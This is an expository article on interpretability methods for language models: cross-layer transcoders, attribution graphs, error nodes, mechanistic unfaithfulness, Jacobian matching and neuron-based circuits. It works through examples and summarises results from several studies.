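| Normalisation denominators | Computed afresh | Copied from the same run |
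| MLP outputs | CLT reconstruction | CLT reconstruction plus the stored error |
| Agreement with the original | Same top token in about 50% of tested cases | Exact on that prompt |

Before each layer, the model divides its activations by normalisation denominators. Holding these denominators and the attention patterns constant leaves the features' thresholds as the only nonlinearities.

The local model matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good. Even an untrained CLT would produce the same match, because the stored errors would supply the entire output of every MLP. The match also does not show that the two models would respond alike to a change, which can only be tested with interventions. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

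### Edges that add up

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to a particular output. It has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the reconstruction errors, and the output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to node $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

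The sum covers every layer where $s$ writes before $t$ takes its input. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the original model's Jacobian from where $s$ writes to where $t$ takes its input, computed with attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs held constant. It adds up all the paths through the residual stream and the attention heads. A path through an MLP appears in the graph as a chain of edges linked by intermediate features.

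The incoming edges of a feature sum to its pre-activation, the value before JumpReLU, because everything between the nodes is linear. The residual stream is a sum of token embeddings, MLP outputs and attention outputs. Each MLP output is a sum of decoder vectors and an error. With the attention pattern held constant, each attention output is a weighted sum of earlier residual streams, which can be broken down in the same way. Repeating this leaves only embeddings, features and errors, and the dot product of each with the feature's encoder vector gives its contribution to the pre-activation. If the model has biases, they add a constant, which *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) lists separately in its version for image generators.

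A model with one MLP layer and a residual stream of two numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is the token "Jordan", with embedding (2, 1). The transcoder has one feature, "basketball", with encoder (1, 1), threshold 2.5 and decoder (0, 1). The logit for the word "basketball" is the dot product of the final residual stream with (0.5, 1).

- From embedding to feature, the edge is (2, 1) · (1, 1) = 3. This exceeds 2.5, so the feature's activation is 3.
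- From embedding to logit, it is (2, 1) · (0.5, 1) = 2.
- From feature to logit, it is 3 × (0, 1) · (0.5, 1) = 3.

These three nodes give a logit of 5. But suppose the original model's MLP wrote (0, 4) where the transcoder wrote (0, 3). The original model's logit is then 6, and an error node of (0, 1) adds the missing 1.

| Source | Edge to the feature | Edge to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Jordan" | 3 | 2 |
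| "Basketball" feature | | 3 |
| Error | | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 6 |

The edges are accurate for this input, but the threshold can make their predictions wrong for other inputs. If the embedding shrank by a fifth, the feature's pre-activation would fall to 2.4, just below the threshold, and the feature would switch off. With the error held constant, the logit would then be 2.6, but the edges would predict 5.

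### Weights that hold for every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the "virtual weight" between two features, which is the product of one's decoder and the other's encoder, is the same for every prompt. Virtual weights are hard to use as a single map of the model because, as Ameisen and colleagues found, many of the largest ones connect features with no clear relation. Millions of features share one residual stream, so some decoders and encoders overlap by accident. Even among the most extreme positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

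One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}.$$

This brings more interpretable links to the top, but some of them have tiny virtual weights and rank highly only because the features occur together. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their link gets a weight of zero.

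The virtual weights were easier to interpret when Ameisen and colleagues restricted them to features active on two-digit additions. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9", for example, connected to features for sums ending in 5.

### Pruning and the two scores

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning method first takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the incoming edges of each node to sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

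$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

The method ranks nodes by their influence on the output logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Because influence is computed from absolute values, it can differ from net effect. If one feature adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, their effects cancel, but both rank as highly influential.

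In the basketball graph, the embedding supplies 2/6 of the logit's input directly and another 3/6 through the feature, so its influence is 5/6. The error node's influence is 1/6. Ameisen and colleagues use such influences to compute two scores:

- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at token embeddings, as opposed to error nodes. Here it is 5/6, or 0.83.
- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The logit has a weight of 1 and a share of 5/6, and the feature has a weight of 0.5 and a share of 1. The score is (0.83 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.89.

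For a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were:

| Transcoders, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and per-layer transcoders have nearly the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length is a likely reason. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, the share of influence that leads back to the prompt is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.41 after four. In a graph for an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

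*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These models are smaller and the prompts are different, so the higher scores don't show that the CLTs are better.

Neither score measures how well the full replacement model works without error nodes. In a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one team fine-tuned GPT-2's transcoders to bring the full replacement's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the errors' share of the graph didn't shrink, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

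The scores also don't cover the last step, in which people simplify the graph. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand into "supernodes" because single features are often very narrow. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The resulting diagrams leave out parts that seem uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". They chose not to measure how much of the output the remaining parts explain.

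### Fidelity in other models

Other researchers have rebuilt language, vision and image-generation models in similar ways. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used per-layer transcoders on four Qwen-3 language models, with prompts from a system that stores and retrieves facts about users. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on CLIP's image encoder. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) put SAE features and error terms into the residual stream of three vision transformers and used attribution patching to estimate the links between neighbouring layers. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders on FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text in several denoising steps.

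| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer language model | Same top token, on text where the original was right but less than 80% sure | About 50% |
| Qwen-3, four sizes | Same top token, on templated prompts | 97–99% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, before and after replacing all MLP layers | 61.7% and 51.1% |
| Three vision transformers | Share of the class score that a chosen circuit preserves | 94%, 85% and 82% |
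| FLUX.1[schnell] | Share of an image feature's pre-activation that comes from other features, after pruning | 46% |

Only the first two rows use the same measure, and their prompts have little in common. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt ended partway through a fixed format, and in one task the next word had to be "add", "update", "delete" or "none". A token this constrained is probably much easier to match than one chosen because the original model was unsure. The 97–99% figure is good evidence for the prompts they went on to study, but weak evidence about Qwen-3 on ordinary text.

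The CLIP figures measure accuracy, not agreement. The drop means at least 10.5% of the photographs went from a right answer to a wrong one, and other answers may have changed too. The CLT explained about 91% of the variance in each layer's output on average, so fairly small errors across twelve layers together reduced accuracy substantially. Per-layer transcoders did slightly better than the CLT here, at 53.9%.

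Replacing the MLP outputs only at the class token, the position from which CLIP takes its image representation, left accuracy at 61.7%. Chatzoudis and colleagues take this as evidence that CLTs can reliably replace the MLPs at that position. But the original MLPs still process every image patch in this test, and the class token gets its information about the image from those patches through attention.

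Kim and colleagues got their percentages from the circuit test that Marks and colleagues call faithfulness. They replaced values outside the circuit with medians and averaged the results over circuits of different sizes. This test doesn't require the features to reproduce the layers' computations.

In the last row, each graph explains one feature at one position and denoising step, not the finished image. Error nodes accounted for another 30% of the pre-activation and the input embeddings for 12%, while thresholds and pruning removed the rest. When the target was a feature in the part of the network that processes the text prompt, other features accounted for 84%. A single fidelity figure would therefore mislead even for this model.

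### Why attention went where it did

An edge between two positions includes the attention weight only as a constant. Suppose the "basketball" feature is active at "Jordan", and a head at the last token attends to "Jordan" with weight 0.5 and copies its content unchanged. The edge from the feature to the logit is then 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The graph doesn't show why the weight is 0.5 rather than 0.

Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the step that most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt", and the model predicted "Sally". Simpler models do this with induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. The attribution graph has edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit, so it shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because the word appeared earlier,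 and not the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

A multiple-choice question gives a similarly empty graph. Haiku answers "B" when asked what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The main source in the graph is a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and the graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues searched separately and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these mattered. They suspect that the features draw attention to that option, but had to guess at parts of the mechanism.

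It is possible to attribute attention scores too, although the arithmetic is different. A head computes its score from the residual streams at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. Both are sums of features, so the score is a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations at the query and key positions, and the approximation leaves out embeddings, errors and biases. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair might be "this token is Aunt" at the query and "the previous token was Aunt" at the key. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 such pairs for every two tokens.

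*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. The research group OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers as well, using sparse attention units. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, can generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead looks for a few interpretable directions in the space shared by queries and keys.

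Explaining a token's attention weight requires explaining the other tokens' scores as well as its own, because the softmax computes each weight from all of them. A token with a score of 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but less than 5% if the other token scores 5.

### Error nodes and silent features

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so every path traced back to one stops there. In an extreme case from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what activated the refusal features. The spelling was unlike the CLT's training data, which probably made its reconstructions poor. This is a problem because unusual prompts are often the ones that most need explaining. Lindsey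 and colleagues also report many graphs in which errors block the important paths.

Features that stay inactive are missing for a different reason. An edge is proportional to the activation of its source, so an inactive feature has no outgoing edges, and the graph leaves it out. But the model's output may depend on that feature being off. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +2 from the form of a question and −3 from a famous name. Its pre-activation is −1, so it stays off. The model answers because of this suppression, but the graph includes neither the feature nor the negative edge into it.

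Ameisen and colleagues found these features by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active on at least one prompt from each pair. An analyst who already suspects a particular feature can also add it to the graph. Mazur and colleagues make this easy by explaining the chosen feature's pre-activation. The edges add up to this value even when it is negative. In one of their graphs, a feature active on the word "dog" had many negative edges and seemed to suppress the features for cats.

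Both approaches require guessing which inactive features might have been active. Because tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for those that a single ablation would activate. In the later replication, Lindsey and colleagues still list finding important suppressive edges as an open problem.

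## Replacements that match the output by a different mechanism

Error nodes show where an attribution graph is incomplete, but a graph can look complete and still be wrong, because a transcoder may reproduce a layer's outputs while computing them differently. A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the component it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting. Many algorithms put a list into the same order, so the sorted list doesn't show which one produced it.

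SAEs don't raise this problem in the same way, because they leave the original model's layers in place. Transcoders replace layers, but they have to predict each layer's output from that layer's input in a single nonlinear step, which limits how far their mechanism can differ from the original's. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree after every step would probably be the same program. Still, Olah constructed a case in which a transcoder uses a different mechanism from the layer it replaces.

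### A transcoder that memorises one input

The original in this example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns the original's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear in 5% of the examples. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and adds

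$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The original layer treats $p$ like any other input, so this feature corresponds to nothing in it. Memorising $p$ pays off because of the sparsity penalty. The original's own neurons need three active features to handle $p$, one for each nonzero number, while the memorised feature handles it alone. How much the transcoder memorised depended on the product of two things: how often $p$ appeared and how strong the penalty was.

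To see the effect on attribution, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. The feature is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, and it writes to the first three outputs. On $p$ it equals 1, which is correct for all three. The transcoder's separate features for these inputs had rotated and no longer activate on $p$, so we can leave them out. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from zero to $p$. The feature is off for the first two-thirds of the path, and after that its slope is 1 for each input. Each input therefore gets a third of the credit for the first output, although the original computes that output from $x_1$ alone.

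| Credit for the first output on $p$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcoder, integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Original, gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Transcoder, gradient times input | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both rows for integrated gradients add up to the correct output of 1, and the reconstruction error on $p$ is zero, so neither check would reveal the mistake. The two models differ on inputs that were rare in the transcoder's training data. For example, at half of $p$, the original's first three outputs are 0.5 each, and the memorised feature's are 0.

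### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The Jacobians of the two models differ even at $p$ itself. For the first three inputs and outputs they are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss:

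$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

At $p$ this penalty is 6, because each of the six off-diagonal entries adds 1. Real layers have thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing the full tables would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead compares $J_{\text{MLP}}v$ with $J_{\text{TC}}v$ for a random direction $v$, which takes little computation and on average gives the same penalty up to a constant.

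The Jacobian is sensible to match because it depends on what a layer computes, not on the particular weights used to compute it. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not the Jacobian. In the absolute-value example, the extra penalty removed the memorised feature, although the features for the three inputs stayed slightly rotated. Olah describes the study as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

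Training could also correct a transcoder's Jacobian without changing its mechanism, by using features with small activations and steep slopes. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a slope of 100 at $x = 1$, but its activation there is only 0.01, so it adds little to a sparsity penalty based on activation size. This is called gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks.

A perfect match isn't necessarily the goal, either. Suppose a network in superposition spreads one feature over ten neurons, each of which also helps represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that copied all ten components would keep the nine it was supposed to remove.

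### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more room to stray, because a feature in an early layer can write the outputs of later layers directly. A small logic network makes this easy to check. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP layer has four neurons, which detect the ways in which a pair can differ:

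$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$, which equals 1 only when both pairs differ. Each of these values has its own direction in the residual stream.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, a CLT trained on all 16 inputs reconstructs the output of both layers perfectly without activating any features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer work as a lookup table. Four each activate on one input combination that makes the whole expression true, and the other four detect a pair of equal inputs. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network do learn the second step.

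A simplified version of one lookup feature is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$. It equals 1 when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1, and 0 on the other 15 inputs. It writes 1 to $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and 1 to $i$ in the second. An attribution graph built on it would have one path, from the inputs through the lookup feature to $i$, although in the original model $i$ depends on the inputs only through $e$ and $g$.

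Deleting $e$ after the first layer exposes the difference. The original's output becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 + 1 - 1) = 0$, but the lookup feature has already written its 1 to $i$. Some inputs outside the 16 also expose it. If $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e$ is 2 and the original outputs 1, while all four lookup features stay at 0.

For attribution, a difference in mechanism matters even if the outputs always agree, because the purpose is to find which parts of the original model to change, and this CLT doesn't show that changing $e$ would affect $i$. This answers the objection that, because a single layer can compute this expression, a CLT that gets every answer right may be harmless unless it mispredicts the model on new inputs.

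### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the shortcut

The CLT's penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one vector and uses its length. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one decoder vector of length 1 each would have a total length of 4.

The tanh widens the gap between the penalty for skipping an intermediate step and the penalty for representing it. Suppose a feature has activation 1 and one decoder of length 1, and the constant inside the tanh is 2. Its penalty is $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. Giving it a second decoder of length 1 raises the penalty to $\tanh(2.83) = 0.99$, but activating another feature in the next layer would add a further 0.96. Skipping the intermediate step therefore adds little to the penalty, and it doesn't change the reconstruction loss as long as the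 outputs match.

A lookup table normally needs far more features than a step-by-step computation, but its size does not discourage the shortcut, because the penalty depends on the number of features active on each input and not on the size of the dictionary. A table with a million entries incurs only a small penalty if only a few are active at a time.

An obvious fix is to measure the length of each decoder vector separately and add the lengths up. In the example, this would raise the penalty on the two-decoder feature only from 0.99 to $\tanh(4) = 0.999$, because the tanh has already levelled off. That may be why an informal trial on Qwen 3 barely changed how active features were distributed across layers. Restricting each feature to the next few layers would block the longest shortcuts, but it would also split up features that really persist through the network.

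### Signs of the shortcut in language models

The evidence from language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits in enough detail to repeat the logic-network test. In a CLT trained on GPT-2 small, layer 0 had more than three times as many active features per token as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the positive contributions to the top prediction came from features in layers 0 and 1 when the graph used a public CLT. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up steadily with depth.

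The penalty would produce both patterns if it encouraged shortcuts. We would also expect them if many features appear early and then persist, which is the redundancy that CLTs are meant to remove.

The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different accounts of the same prediction. Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph combines features for words related to selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features look general, since they activated as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph has no equivalent features, and most of its paths run directly from early token features to the output, as if the model had memorised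 the text.

Steering shows that Gemma's output is sensitive to the verb direction, so the CLT's graph leaves out something that can affect the prediction. But steering doesn't prove that Gemma relies on this direction when it recites the licence. The model might use a memorised lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would have added a step.

Ameisen and colleagues point out that their CLT may take a shortcut. In the capital-city analogy, the per-layer graph contains Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other through several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT misrepresents the mechanism.

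Blocking the information that passes from one layer to the next would be a sharper test. The behaviour should survive if several layers are writing the same feature in parallel, but fail if a later layer needs the earlier layer's result, as in the logic network.

### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues ran several tests of whether their graphs predict the effects of changes inside the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and measured how far the model's output distribution shifted. A feature's influence in the graph, which includes indirect paths, predicted the size of this shift best. The feature's direct edge to the output came second, and its activation came last.

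They also recorded how each ablation changed the activations of later features. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72. This is a good result, but the test is lenient. It compares only the sizes of effects, so it can't show whether the graph is right about one feature raising or lowering another. Direct links are also almost certain to pass, because the ablation removes a feature's decoder vectors from the residual stream and the CLT's own encoder then measures the later feature, with attention held fixed. If the graph contains a chain from A to B to C, ablating A will reduce B nearly automatically, so only the change in C tests whether the original model passes the effect along as the graph predicts.

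A stricter test made the same change to the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their activations changed layer by layer. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The angle between them is about 37 degrees.

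The discrepancies then compounded over the following layers. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and its size could be very far off, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the normalisation denominators are the cause. The original model recomputes them after a change, which keeps activations from growing too large, but the local replacement model holds them fixed. Per-layer transcoders matched the direction about as well. Their squared error started smaller but grew slightly faster in the largest transcoders.

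A replacement model can score better on fidelity without responding to perturbations more like the original model. CLTs with larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and agreed with the original's predictions more often, but if anything they responded to perturbations slightly less faithfully.

The case studies held up better than these averages suggest, partly because the researchers tested them less strictly. They usually changed a whole group of related features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and chose the layer range where the effect was largest. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to change the output. The evidence therefore supports the graphs' broad claims about groups of features a few layers apart better than it supports the weight of any particular long path.

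Training can address some of this directly. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) trained sparse transcoders to run beside a base model's MLPs and supply the difference between that model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from it. They trained the transcoders to match activations and outputs, and added a "bridging loss". For this loss, they ran one model up to some layer, passed its activations to the remaining layers of the other, and penalised any change in the final output. They did this in both directions at every layer.

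Replacing only some of the layers never caused a larger output error than replacing all of them, so later layers were apparently not just correcting errors from earlier ones. An intervention found on the rebuilt model also carried over to the original. Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the rebuilt model more than halved its response length, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy.

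The difference between two related models is much easier to learn than a whole MLP, since at most about ten features per token were active. The partial replacements also used unperturbed inputs. It is not yet known whether a bridging loss would stop perturbation errors from compounding in a full replacement model.

### Features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* asks which transcoder features correspond to something in the layer they replace. The models it studies have gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ has the activation

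$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\, u_i.$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the dot products of the input with two weight vectors, and $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to zero when $g_i$ is strongly negative and close to $g_i$ when $g_i$ is large and positive. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign responds mainly to one input direction. The study treats the two signs as separate units. It defines a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

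Such features were common in the later layers of 13 public transcoders. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 9% of the dictionary but 64% of activations. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations.

The study then compared the layer's Jacobian with the transcoder's. Each active feature adds the outer product of its decoder and encoder directions to the transcoder's Jacobian, so a researcher can compute the Jacobian for any subset of features. The study measured agreement as the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians, flattened into vectors. For the absolute-value layer and its memorised feature, the similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \times 3) = 0.58$, even though the outputs are identical.

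The Gemma 3 4B transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and all its other features together scored only about 0.05. A score of 1 isn't possible, because a few dozen active features can't reproduce every direction in a large Jacobian. But in the later layers, keeping an equal number of the original neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders did.

Training the same transcoder twice from different random starts gave further evidence. These are the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with transcoders that keep the 64 highest activations:

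| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about thirty times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of stable features. About 98% of the largest transcoder's features would not reappear if an analyst retrained it.

The result depends on the type of transcoder, though. A JumpReLU transcoder with a dictionary of 262,000 features had about 67,000 stable features but only 13,000 neuron features, so most of the stable features were not copies of neurons. The study does not explain these features. Many of the unstable features in the first type of transcoder had also stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Some of the variation between runs may therefore be due to incomplete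 training rather than a lack of structure to find.

### Reconstruction and replacement can pull apart

Neurons may account for most of the agreement, but keeping only the most active ones does not by itself make a good replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons above an activation threshold did worse than both kinds of transcoder on every measure, and the comparison on Gemma 3 4B reproduced this. In that comparison, training a single linear map to correct each layer's pruned output then brought the KL divergence from the original model below that of the transcoders, though the reconstruction error remained substantially higher. Further corrections reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence, which suggests that transcoders use part of their capacity to reconstruct activity that hardly affects the output.

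The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear maps were trained partly on the KL divergence itself, whereas a standard transcoder only learns to reconstruct its layer. In the replication that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, fine-tuning GPT-2's transcoders on the full model's predictions also lowered their KL divergence. A fair comparison would include this kind of training for both.

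Interventions on addition in Llama-3.1-8B give a more direct test. Earlier work found 28 neurons in layer 18 whose removal reduces accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a public transcoder, 87 features write to the same part of the activation space. Of these, 63 match the neurons' output directions closely and the other 24 only loosely.

| Features whose contribution is removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
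| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 loosely matched features | Almost unchanged |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats the 24 loosely matched features as artefacts of training because removing them has no noticeable effect. That is hard to accept given the last two rows, which show a further 45-point drop when the 24 are removed after the 63. This resembles the OR example, in which interchangeable features look unimportant when ablated separately. The 24 may have no counterparts among the neurons, but together they still account for part of the layer's contribution to addition.

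The study also looked at two public CLTs. The less a feature resembled any neuron in its own layer, the more of its output it wrote to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The researchers take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections don't match the original model's computation. That would fit the shortcut in the logic network, but a concept that several layers build up together wouldn't match one neuron in one layer either, so the correlation is consistent with either a shortcut or a legitimate cross-layer feature. Like the Jacobian results, it also describes weights and derivatives, not the effects of interventions.

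### Where learned features do better

Learned features have clear advantages over neurons when the aim is to name things. One test used 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, the researchers picked the single unit that best detected it and checked whether the text that activated that unit most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder and for none with neurons. On Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% for a transcoder with a special training objective, 2.6% for an ordinary transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

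The neurons' failure was easy to miss because probes on them still detected the phrases well. A neuron can be more active on "social security" than on similar phrases but still be far more active on something else.

Learned features also keep their meaning over a wider range of activations than neurons do. A language model could identify a neuron's theme about as reliably as a transcoder feature's when the examples came from the highest activations. The neurons' themes became noticeably harder to identify when the examples came from the whole range. Attribution graphs built on the best transcoders had higher replacement scores than neuron graphs with the same number of active units, but graphs built on the other type of transcoder did not.

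None of these advantages shows that the original model uses the learned features as units. A feature that activates only on "social security" is a convenient way to describe a layer, but the layer may still handle the phrase through many neurons that each do other things. The description may be enough for an analyst who wants to know what information is present, but it isn't enough for one who wants to know how the layer computes its output.

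### Circuits built directly on neurons

Researchers can also avoid an unfaithful replacement by working directly with the original model's neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons are the more faithful basis because they need no reconstruction and leave no error term. Their circuit of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement also passed the completeness test, because removing those neurons destroyed nearly all of the model's performance on the task.

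RelP, the attribution method behind this result, freezes normalisation denominators, attention weights and the gate's nonlinear factor at their current values before taking derivatives. It also halves the derivative wherever the model multiplies two quantities. In the AND example, $c_1 c_2$, this would give each feature 0.5, as Shapley values do, instead of 1. RelP takes one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients in the same study takes ten, and it found smaller circuits for the same performance.

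RelP's scores are still estimates, but a bad estimate leads only to a poor choice of neurons, and running the original model with the other neurons ablated will reveal it. A transcoder's units, by contrast, may correspond to nothing in the original model. Arora and colleagues also applied the method to questions that ask for the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the answer.

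Neurons lack obvious names. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", for example, three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Teddy". A transcoder trained on the same model has a feature that activates only on "red", and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that a weighted sum of four neurons has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with that feature's decoder direction. The "red or transparent" neuron has a weight of 0.68 and the colour neuron 0.38. The analyst can therefore use the transcoder feature to name the combination, and test it by ablating those neurons in the original model.
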